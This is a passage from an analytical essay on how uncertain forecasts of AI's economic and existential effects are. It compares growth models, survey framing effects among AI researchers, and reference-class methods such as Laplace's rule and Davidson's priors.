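| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30.25 | 2,550 | 91% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, output can never exceed 2, however much machine work is added, because every product still needs some human work and the amount of human work hasn't increased. Economists call an input that limits output in this way a weak link or bottleneck. At an elasticity of 1 or above, output grows without limit as machine work increases.

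Past data may not settle the question, because the three economies still differ by less than 10% after machine work has doubled (first column of results). When machine work rises by 1%, output rises by about 0.5% at all three elasticities. Hulten's theorem works well for small changes for the same reason, so Acemoglu's method could be sound for the next decade even in an economy that later behaved like Korinek's.

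An elasticity below 1 also restricts growth less than the word "bottleneck" suggests. At 0.9, the ceiling in this example is 512 times the starting output. If the ceiling is high enough, the mathematical difference between a bounded and an unbounded economy may not matter in practice for centuries.

### What bears on the elasticity

Most of the evidence comes from older machines. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a review of many studies that argues for an average elasticity of 0.3 between capital and labour, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks. They reason that firms can also respond to cheap machines by giving them tasks that people used to do, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are, so the capital–labour elasticity is an upper limit for the elasticity between tasks.

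They also look at computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. In the example above, machines' share of income falls as their number grows only if the elasticity is below 1. This evidence is useful because computers are close to AI and their quantity has changed so much. However, for most of that period computers did a fairly limited range of work. If a machine keeps moving into new tasks, its share of income could rise even if the tasks are hard to substitute for one another.

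None of these estimates measures AI directly. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models developing economies, notes that one of the main estimates, 0.5 to 0.7, is for traditional capital. In its model, the effect of AI on wages changes sign when the elasticity between AI and labour passes 1. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) has a similar reversal, at a threshold that depends on capital's share of output. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), the elasticity changes when transformative AI arrives. Human thinking, essential until then, becomes replaceable, and physical capital becomes the new bottleneck. If so, even perfect measurements from the past would not give the elasticity after transformative AI arrives.

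Recent work has narrowed one part of the dispute. Modellers who expect fast growth and those who expect slow growth can now both assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. They differ over how many tasks machines will take over, how soon, and whether people will always do some of them.

### The last few tasks

In Jones and Tonetti's model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, but the tasks are poor substitutes for one another. If machines became infinitely good at a fixed set of tasks that account for a share *s* of today's costs, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. As a rough stand-in for thinking work, the set could cover half of all labour income, or about a third of the economy. Output would then rise by less than a fifth at their elasticity of 0.3, rise by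 half at 0.5, and more than triple at 0.75.

They then let automation spread. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for research that yields more ideas. Jones and Tonetti fit the model to American data since 1950 and run it forward with three assumptions about the last tasks:

- **Some tasks stay human.** If machines can never do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work.
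- **Human tasks dwindle but never vanish.** Growth keeps rising slowly for a very long time.
- **Machines take over everything by some date.** Growth explodes, and in the equations income becomes infinite within a finite time.

If machines improve at the pace of American business as a whole, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its earlier trend in all of them. If every machine instead improves as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must still do some essential task.

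The case in which human tasks dwindle also shows how an input can act like a structural assumption. Its long-run growth rate is Φ*n*/(1 − Φ), where *n* is population growth, set at 1% a year, and Φ measures how strongly progress feeds on itself. Jones and Tonetti get a Φ of 0.95 from data on business as a whole, which implies eventual growth of 19% a year. At 0.90, growth would be 9%, and above 1 it explodes. Φ depends on past rates of automation, which they estimated by having ChatGPT research a list of tasks, so a modest measurement error could change the answer from finite to explosive growth. When an input's plausible range includes such a threshold, calling the uncertainty parametric or structural makes little practical difference.

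Other economists disagree about how much the last tasks left to humans would limit growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only when machines have removed the vast majority of weak links. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies human checking of AI's work as the last weak link, and argues that it would prevent explosive growth even if machines did 99% of everything else. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

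### GATE

*GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, also has an elasticity below 1 between tasks, but it gives much faster growth. In GATE, investment pays for computing power and for research into better chips and algorithms. More computing power allows AI to do more tasks and do each on a larger scale, and part of the extra output goes to further investment. The default elasticity of about 0.6 comes from estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labour.

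When it launched the model, Epoch AI reported growth of 2 to 20 times the recent average of 3% a year while automation spreads. Potlogea and Ho (2025) found in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth could exceed 20% a year when AI could do only 30% of tasks. The model's default settings also gave growth of 23% in 2027 and an ideal investment in AI of $25 trillion in 2025. They consider the growth figure extremely unlikely and cannot fully explain why actual investment is so much lower.

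They tried to make the model predict slower growth. Lowering the elasticities usually didn't prevent a surge. They then added three obstacles at once: AI developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors who doubt that full automation is possible, and workers who never move from automated tasks to others. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and became explosive near full automation.

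A different assumption does reverse the long-run result. By default, AI in GATE can eventually do every task, but Epoch AI's documentation describes a setting that stops automation at, say, 80% of tasks. Growth can then surge temporarily by a large amount, but it must fall back towards the rate of population growth, 0.25% a year by default, because the model contains no other lasting source of progress. Letting AI speed up research in general would change the model in the opposite direction. Epoch AI left this out partly because it makes growth accelerate without limit for many input values. Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the model, objected that its treatment of AI research amounted to ignoring superhuman performance.

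Jones and Tonetti's model and GATE differ greatly in speed, but in both, the long-run answer reverses depending on whether some essential work is always done by humans.

### A test for contradiction

Two published models contradict each other in the relevant sense only if their answers still conflict when compared fairly. An analyst can check this in four steps.

1. **Align the question.** The models should give the same quantity, for the same place and period, on the same assumption about what AI can do. "Explosive growth" needs particular care. Potlogea and Ho use it for growth above 30% a year, while in Jones and Tonetti's model it means income that becomes infinite in finite time.
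2. **Align the inputs.** Each model should run on the same values wherever it uses the same input. Labels can mislead here too. Jones and Tonetti count 81% of tasks as automated by 2023, because their list includes work that machines took over long ago. GATE's percentages refer mainly to work that people still do, so 30% in GATE is not an earlier stage than 81% in the other model.
3. **Vary the structure.** The analyst changes one structural assumption at a time and discards any version that fits the past clearly worse than the others.
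4. **Look for a change in kind.** Growth of 2% in one version and 3% in another is a difference of degree. Growth that fades in one version and accelerates without limit in another is a difference in kind, as is any change that would reverse the decision at hand. The analyst should set this boundary before seeing the results.

Acemoglu's and Korinek's estimates fail the first step, so the gap between them is not evidence of contradiction. Jones and Tonetti's three assumptions about the last tasks pass all four steps. The three versions address the same question with the same other inputs, and each can match the record since 1950, but their long-run answers range from near-stagnation to explosive growth. By this sign, the long-run effect of AI on growth is deeply uncertain.

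The case is weaker for the next ten or twenty years. Over that period, Jones and Tonetti's results depend heavily on how fast machines improve and hardly at all on the assumption about the last tasks. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to their paper, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation to come sooner. Researchers can measure the speed of improvement as the years pass, although they may not agree on it in time to be useful.

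Comparing GATE directly with Jones and Tonetti's model would be more convincing than varying each model separately. Epoch AI says researchers in the field have neglected this kind of comparison.

### When the test misleads

Models can agree because they share a mistake. GATE and Jones and Tonetti's model both put the elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1, but both base this on studies of how older capital substitutes for labour, so their agreement is little more evidence than one model would provide. Both also use a fixed list of tasks. If AI creates kinds of work that are not on the list, comparing the two models will not reveal the error. GATE also does not model training data separately, although *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats data, along with labour and computing power, as a possible bottleneck in AI research. An analyst should therefore check what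 all the models leave out before relying on their agreement.

Implausible models cause the opposite error. Anyone can write equations that yield growth of 1,000% a year, so the spread of published answers means little until someone has removed the models that already conflict with the evidence. GATE's default figure for investment in 2025 conflicts with it, for example. Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry version, which they offer as an extreme case, begins with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate. But the failure of one set of inputs isn't enough reason to discard a model's whole structure. Modelers also risk tuning a model until it looks reasonable. Potlogea and Ho worry that each bottleneck they add to make GATE's results less extreme brings them closer to forcing the answer they expected.

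Some questions about AI have no formal models to compare. Charles Jones has modelled how much existential risk a society should accept in exchange for growth from AI, but the risk itself is an assumption in his model. Economists can build on national accounts and a century of growth theory, while nobody has comparable equations for whether an AI system would try to take power. The absence of contradictory models on such a question doesn't show that experts agree, because it may mean that too little is known to build a credible model.

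### Running many structures without weights

Exploratory modelling lets analysts use contradictory models without first deciding which is right. *Managing deep uncertainty* (Kwakkel, 2017) describes it as a large set of what-if experiments, each showing how the world would behave if one combination of assumptions were true. The analyst assembles model structures and inputs that are consistent with the available data, runs many combinations, and searches the results for the conditions under which a plan fails, without assigning a probability to any run.

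The table uses Jones and Tonetti's formula to show the factor by which output would rise if machines became infinitely good at a given share of the economy's work and nothing else changed.

| Share of work | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.6 (GATE's default) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 100 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,200 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

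Moving across a row changes the size of the gain, while moving from 99% to 100% automation removes the limit on it. Someone planning for the very long run would therefore learn more from studying which tasks might stay human than from estimating the elasticity more precisely. For someone planning for an economy with 95% automation, the elasticity matters a great deal, because the gain could be 3.6 times or 100 times depending on its value. We can reach both conclusions without estimating how likely any cell is.

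The fraction of cells that show a given result depends on which runs the analyst chose, so it should not be read as a probability. Three of the twelve cells have no limit, but that does not make unlimited growth 25% likely, because another row at 90% would have lowered the fraction to a fifth. Choosing which runs to include is also a judgment about plausibility. This table leaves out elasticities above 1, which comes close to giving them a probability of zero, and someone who believes that AI will be unlike earlier machines would object to that omission.

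## Answers that change with the wording of the question

When nobody has a credible model, as with extinction, much of the evidence is people's answers to researchers' questions. Those answers are weaker evidence if an equivalent question would have produced different ones.

Probability theory requires that two descriptions of the same event get the same probability. A nurse who knows that 2% of patients react badly to a drug can restate this as 98% who do not, or as 1 in 50. Someone without a figure can't convert one wording into another this way.

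Researchers test whether wording changes answers with a split-sample experiment. They write two versions of a question that a consistent person would have to answer the same way, and give each respondent one version at random. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in knowledge and outlook, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference. Asking everybody both versions would need fewer people, but respondents may notice the repetition and make their answers match. The split design can miss an effect because it compares groups. If a wording raises half the answers and lowers the other half, the group medians may agree even though individuals are inconsistent.

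### How people construct an answer

Few people can recall the chance that machines will outperform surgeons by 2040 the way they recall their own age, so they have to work out an answer in the minute or so that a survey allows. On the usual psychological account, they think of some reasons for and against, roughly judge how strong those reasons are, and express that judgment on the question's scale. The wording can influence every step. An example brings some reasons to mind and not others, a scale from 0 to 100 makes 1 look tiny, and a list of years suggests when the event might happen.

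The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed in 1994 that listing the ways an event can happen makes it seem more likely. They asked students to estimate the chance that a death in the United States had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. When they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the average answers added up to 73%, although these three categories together make up all natural causes. Tversky and Koehler concluded that people judge descriptions rather than events, and that a fuller description reminds them of cases they had overlooked.

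The same thing could happen in arguments about AI. Listing everything that must go right for humanity to survive, or everything that must go wrong for it to die out, could make the writer's conclusion seem more likely without adding any evidence.

But statisticians know how many deaths have natural causes. The students were inconsistent about a question that has a well-established answer, so a framing effect alone doesn't show that a question is deeply uncertain.

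### Every task and every occupation

The largest body of evidence on AI questions comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in October 2025 using a survey from October 2023. They received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI venues the year before, about 15% of those they reached. They offered $50 and kept the invitations vague to avoid hearing mainly from people with strong views about AI's future. Only 8% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when machines would match people.

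Each respondent was randomly given one of two questions about that moment. One group forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other forecast when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore jobs such as jury service in which being human is itself an advantage.

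Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average reached a 50% chance in 2047 that machines would be better than people at every task, but only in 2116 that they would be able to do every occupation. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that are better at every task should already be able to do every job. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had similar gaps, of about 75 and 104 years.

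The survey also varied the format. Half the respondents saw fixed probabilities and gave the number of years until the chance of the event would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half saw fixed numbers of years, for most questions 10, 20 and 50, and gave the chance that the event would happen within each period. Both formats produce points on the same curve of probability over time. For every task, however, the chance reached 50% at 17 years in the fixed-probability group's answers and at 34 years in the fixed-year group's.

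Three more groups answered questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. One group estimated the probability that advances in AI would cause it, another the probability that human inability to control AI would cause it, and the third the probability that advances in AI would cause it within 100 years.

| Change of wording | What consistency requires | First wording | Second wording |
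|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities, then fixed years | Same answer | 17 years to a 50% chance | 34 years |
| Every task, then every occupation | Second no later, if jobs are bundles of tasks | 24 years to a 50% chance | 93 years |
| AI advances cause extinction, then loss of control does | Second no higher | 47% of respondents gave at least 10% | 51% |
| Extinction at any time, then within 100 years | Second no higher | 47% of respondents gave at least 10% | 41% |

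Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second version should have received lower answers than the first. It received slightly higher ones, as Tversky and Koehler's work would predict for a question that names a specific cause. But with groups of this size, a gap of four percentage points could easily be due to chance. The 100-year limit lowered answers, as it logically should.

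Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave half the 2023 respondents an extra example of such research, on bias. The two groups gave nearly identical answers. We would expect this if people already had an opinion, but the change in wording was also very mild.

### How much of the 69 years is framing

Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap between tasks and occupations. Respondents may have been consistent if they understood the two questions as describing different events. They might, for example, take a "task" to be something short and well specified, and an "occupation" to include responsibility, physical work and vague expectations. Some other answers support this reading. Respondents expected machines to be able to replace surgeons and AI researchers later than they expected them to be better at every task, even though each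 of these is a single occupation.

The occupation question also had a different introduction. Respondents first forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. This amounts to listing obstacles, which could make a long delay seem more likely. The survey's short tasks looked much easier, and respondents gave all but six of the 39 at least an even chance of being feasible for AI within ten years.

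Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", but this difference can explain little of the gap. Drawing a straight line between the two published dates for tasks gives about a 30% chance by 2037, compared with 10% for occupations. For the assumption alone to explain that difference, respondents would have had to expect major disruption to prevent about two-thirds of the cases in which machines would otherwise have succeeded by then.

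The year 2116 also depends partly on the fitted curves, since half the respondents gave no probability for anything more than 50 years away. But the curves did not create the gap, because it is proportionally almost as large for the 10% dates, which are much closer to the survey date. Those dates, 2027 and 2037, were 4 and 14 years away, a factor of 3.5, compared with a factor of 3.9 for the 50% dates.

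Changing the question's format without changing the event moved the date by a factor of 2. If the introduction and the word "occupation" had a framing effect of similar size, a real difference in meaning would account for the remaining factor of about 1.9. It is therefore reasonable to guess that framing and meaning each account for half the gap, measured in ratios, but this assumes that the two kinds of rewording have similar effects. A better experiment would give both groups the same introduction and the same assumption about disruption, and change only the word "task" to "occupation".

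Events since 2023 have made some of these dates look too late, but we can compare the wordings without knowing which date was right. Anyone who quotes 2047 as the year AI researchers expect machines to overtake people should also quote 2116, or explain why the task question is the better one. One reason to prefer it is that respondents also estimated progress in their own areas of AI, and extending those estimates at a constant rate gives a median of 19 years to human level, which is much closer to the 24 years implied by 2047 than to the 93 implied by 2116.

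### From 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect in a survey it ran alongside its 2022 tournament. Williams, in an account written with the institute, describes the 912 respondents as college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States. They gave a median chance of 5% that humanity would be extinct by 2100, and 2% that AI would be the cause. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming American president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

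| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The institute changed both the format and the examples at once, and did not compare randomly chosen halves of the sample. The new medians are close to the presidential example, so respondents may have looked for something rarer than lightning and settled near the longest odds they had seen. The percentage format may have distorted answers in the other direction, since few people would think of typing 0.000003%, and someone who considers extinction practically impossible might put 1%. Randomly assigning a different combination of format and examples to each group, with every combination covered, would separate the two causes.

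The estimate for AI changed little relative to the estimate for all causes. Its median was two-fifths of the all-cause median in the first format and half of it in the second. Respondents seem to have had a fairly steady idea of AI's share of the danger but almost no idea of its absolute size.

It is unclear how far this applies to experts. Grace and colleagues suggest that researchers' knowledge and quantitative training may protect them from shifts this large, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change an estimate by a factor of 750. The general agreement between answers to their extinction questions doesn't settle this, because all the questions asked for percentages. If that format inflates small probabilities, it would have inflated the answers to every version.

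A steady median can also hide changes in the answers. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, was 5% each time. But between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. People may keep choosing 5% because it is a convenient round number, whatever the wording.

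### Shares of a vote reported as probabilities

A dispute in November 2025 shows how easily two different questions can be mistaken for one. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's first survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. It asked members what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, originally reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

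Readers objected that the experts had forecast shares of a vote. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. Barnfield et al. explain that converting one figure into the other precisely requires knowing how uncertain the vote share is.

The panel question has a similar problem. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a probability *p*, and expects a share *a* of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and a share *b* to choose it if it does not. The forecaster's expected share is then

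*s* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

and this is the best answer under the squared-error scoring that the institute used. An answer of 23% is compatible with quite different beliefs about AI:

| Panel choosing "rapid" if it happens | Panel choosing "rapid" if it does not | Implied probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 70% | 5% | 28% |

The institute accepted the objection. By early December it had corrected both the announcement and the full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). According to the new text, the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario.

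The correction could not show what respondents had meant. The question and its scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering the simpler question about probability instead. The institute chose the indirect wording so that the forecasts could be scored. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes. Critics replied that the survey could have asked for a plain probability as well. The institute also said that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence.

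Another complaint was that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress, including household robots that could load a dishwasher, and that this might have raised people's expectations. The institute answered that respondents only had to pick the closest scenario, and that some thought AI had already reached the slow one.

A probability and a share of votes are different quantities, so none of this is a framing effect. A researcher who gave the two questions to random halves of the panel should expect different answers even from perfectly consistent people. Before treating a gap as a sign of deep uncertainty, an analyst therefore has to check that the versions are equivalent and that respondents read them as the author intended.

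### Measuring the effect against a control

A usable measure divides the gap between two wordings by the ordinary spread of answers to one of them:

wording ratio = difference between the two medians ÷ distance between the quartiles within one wording

The ratio is how far the wording moves the typical answer, divided by the width of the middle half of the group's answers. Both should be measured in log-odds for small probabilities and in logarithms of the number of years for dates. At a ratio of 0.1, the choice of wording matters much less than the choice of respondent. At a ratio of 2, the wording moves the typical answer by twice the width of the middle half.

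The analyst then calculates the same ratio for a control question with a known answer. The control should use the same two formats and have an answer of roughly the same size, which respondents can work out without having memorised it. The chance that a fair coin lands heads 24 times in a row, about 1 in 17 million, would suit the extinction survey. In the next table, the medians for AI are the survey's real results, but the coin results and the spread of 2 log-odds units for every question are invented.

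| Question | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X | Gap in log-odds | Wording ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| Coin, if respondents handle tiny numbers badly | 1% | 1 in 5 million | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| Coin, if they handle them well | 0.00002% | 1 in 12 million | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If respondents' answers about the coin also changed greatly with the wording, most of the effect on the AI question would come from their trouble with tiny numbers, and it would be only weak evidence of deep uncertainty. If their answers about the coin stayed stable, that would show they could cope with tiny numbers but still had no stable answer about AI, which would be good evidence that they lacked a settled probability. Without a control question, the factor of 750,000 is compatible with either explanation.

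The two date formats in the researchers' survey could also be tested on a question that life tables already answer. One group would estimate the chance that a healthy 40-year-old dies within 10, 20 and 50 years, and the other would estimate how long it takes for that chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. If the second group's dates were again about half as far away as the first group's, the format would be distorting answers even when actuaries know the true probabilities.

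Dividing the gap by the spread makes the effect look small wherever respondents disagree widely, so an analyst should report the raw gap too. Small groups also differ by chance, and people answer inconsistently even when the wording stays the same. This inconsistency may explain some of the changed answers when the Forecasting Research Institute repeated its question about AI's importance. Giving two random groups identical wording shows how large a gap to expect from chance and inconsistency alone.

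### Training, incentives and discussion

Training in probability should help with the part of the effect that comes from handling numbers badly, and superforecasters handle numbers better than most people. But the superforecasting programme was meant to help intelligence analysts, so it needed questions that would resolve quickly and did not aim to estimate the chances of extreme events (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022). Skill at telling 60% from 70% may not carry over to telling 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000.

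Knowing more about the subject does not clearly push estimates in one direction either. Among the AI researchers, 71% of those who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. Grace and colleagues note that thinking about the subject may improve forecasts, but that worried people may also think about it more. The comparison doesn't show whether the answers of those who had thought a lot would change less if the question were reworded.

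Paying respondents for accuracy gives them a reason to read carefully and do the arithmetic. It works best when someone can check the answer fairly soon, and it can't work for forecasts of extinction because nobody would be left to collect the payment. Researchers can instead reward forecasts of what other people will say, but this can make a question easier to misread, as it did in the three-scenario dispute, where the institute asked about the panel's votes so that answers could be scored.

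No study has properly tested whether discussion reduces the effect of a question's format. The estimates in the 2022 tournament run by Karger and colleagues persisted through months of argument, but people who see only one format can keep giving a number that another format would have changed. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute listed better ways of eliciting low probabilities among its next research topics.

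A more direct test would take people who had answered in one format, show them the other, and point out any contradiction. Some would recognise a mistake, choose one of the two figures and explain why, in which case the original gap was not a sign of deep uncertainty. If well-informed people saw that 2% and 1 in 30 million could not both be right and still had no reason to prefer either, that would be much stronger evidence that they did not know the probability.

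## No comparable past cases to estimate from

A person who cannot choose between 2% and 1 in 30 million would normally look for similar cases and count how often the event happened. For example, if 500 of the 10,000 drivers in a city had an accident last year, a car insurer can estimate another driver's chance of an accident in a year at 5%. The 10,000 drivers are the reference class, and the estimate is good if the causes of their accidents apply to the other driver in about the same way.

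### One driver, many classes

Suppose the new driver is 20 years old and has a car that brakes automatically. In the same city, 9% of 20-year-olds had an accident, and so did 3% of people whose cars brake automatically. Both figures are correct, and the driver belongs to both groups. The insurer could look only at 20-year-olds with automatic brakes, but there may be just four of them. If one crashed, the frequency would be 25%, but four drivers are too few for a reliable estimate. Adding more details eventually leaves only the new driver, who has no record.

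Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that all the main interpretations of probability have a version of it, although it is usually considered a difficulty only for people who define probability as a frequency. Someone who treats 5% as a personal degree of belief still has to explain why it isn't 3% or 9%. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues similarly that changing the interpretation doesn't settle which facts should constrain the belief. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single case.

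Every event belongs to many classes, so the problem alone can't identify deeply uncertain questions. The choice of class matters more for some questions than for others. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) describe a spectrum that runs from coin tosses through car accidents and geopolitics to human extinction from AI. They suggest that an estimate of car accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data set, which insurers can tolerate. A question shows this sign of deep uncertainty when several defensible classes give widely different answers.

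An analyst can measure how much an estimate depends on the choice of reference class by listing the classes, with a reason for each, before calculating anything, and then dividing the highest odds by the lowest. For a driver whose estimates range from 5% to 6%, the ratio is 1.2. A low ratio can still mislead if the process that produced the past cases has changed. Before 2007, American lenders had decades of mortgage records in which nationwide falls in house prices were rare, but those records came from a period of stricter lending.

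### Laplace's rule

For a milestone that nobody has reached, such as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person, the only count available is the number of years without success. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases, using the example of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule assumes that success has the same unknown chance every year, and that before the first year every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* years of failure, the chance that the next year also fails is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Multiplying these chances over *m* years gives (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), so the chance of success within *m* years is

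*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

For a ten-year forecast made in 2026, the answer depends on when the count begins.

| Counting from | Reason for starting there | Years without success | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | Machines were beginning to take over human work | 226 | 4% |
| 1956 | A workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field | 70 | 12% |
| 2012 | Neural networks made a breakthrough in recognising images | 14 | 40% |

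The highest probability is between nine and ten times the lowest (about 15 times in odds), even though all three calculations use the same rule and the same undisputed fact that nobody has succeeded yet. Each start date implies a different view of which past years resemble the next ten.

The rule's assumptions are also doubtful. The rule assumes a constant yearly chance of success, which is implausible when the number of researchers and their computing power are growing fast. It initially treats every value of that chance as equally likely, which implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Those figures are too high to believe for an ambitious project. The rule also ignores progress. Counting from 1956, its estimated chance of success within ten years would have fallen from 48% in 1966 to 20% in 1996 and 12% today, even though AI improved over that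 period.

Past predictions are a similarly flawed reference class. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would reach such milestones, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past failures. But until a milestone arrives, every prediction of it whose date has passed must have failed, so we would see the same unbroken run of failures whether the milestone was a year away or a century away.

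### Davidson's refinement

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to repair Laplace's rule, mainly by replacing the 50% chance of success in the first year with a much lower figure based on other technologies. If that figure is 1/*N* and the rest of Laplace's set-up stays the same, the chance of success within *m* years is *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). Setting *N* to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. The table applies the formula to the ten years from 2026.

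| Counting from | First-year chance 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 4.2% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| 1956 | 12% | 5.6% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| 2012 | 40% | 8.1% | 3.1% | 1.0% |

Davidson's central choice for the first-year chance is 1/300. At that value the start date hardly matters, because someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. But the forecast then depends on the first-year chance, which Davidson needed reference classes to choose.

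Davidson's report used four reference classes. Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is explicitly trying to build seemed the most relevant, but this class supported a first-year chance of success anywhere from 1/3,000 to 1/50. Counting from 1956, that range gives a ten-year chance of between 0.3% and 8%. Technologies that transformed work and society suggested a first-year chance below 1/130, assuming history contains two of them. A check that the method would not predict too many breakthroughs in other fields suggested an upper limit of between 1/300 and 1/100. Notable mathematical conjectures had the best data, with about 1 in 170 open conjectures solved each year. As often happens with unusual events, Davidson considered this best-documented class the least informative, because proving a theorem is probably not much like building a general intelligence.

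Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak. After also counting researchers' work and computing power instead of years, the report put the chance of such AI by 2036 at about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. It deliberately left out evidence about how close AI had come, which Davidson acknowledged some people would consider the most important evidence. After five years of rapid progress, that omission matters much more, so the estimate is now mainly of historical interest. The method still shows how a careful choice of classes can make one arbitrary input almost harmless, although in this case it moved the disagreement to another input.

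### The argument that extinction has no class

Forecasters can at least count years without success, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no past cases can be used to estimate the probability of human extinction caused by AI. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or personal judgment, and they reject all three for AI extinction.

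They consider three classes of past cases that others have proposed for induction, and dismiss them because none bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Rough estimates based on these classes do little to narrow the answer.

Many species have gone extinct, but the estimate of our own risk from AI depends on which of them we compare ourselves to. If a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, its chance of dying out in a given century is about 1 in 10,000. However, most genera of large mammals in the Americas disappeared after people arrived, although a changing climate may have contributed. Comparing ourselves only to large animals that met a more capable newcomer would therefore suggest a chance above one half. To choose between these comparisons, we would need to know whether advanced AI would treat us as people treated mammoths, which is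 most of what we are trying to forecast.

There have been very few transformations like the industrial revolution. If we also count the spread of farming, humanity has survived two out of two. Laplace's rule would then give a 1 in 4 chance that the next one is fatal, but only because two cases are too few to move the estimate far from its starting point of one half. The count is also biased, since nobody would be here to record a transformation that had killed everyone. These cases may help us estimate how quickly a new technology spreads, which is what people usually propose them for.

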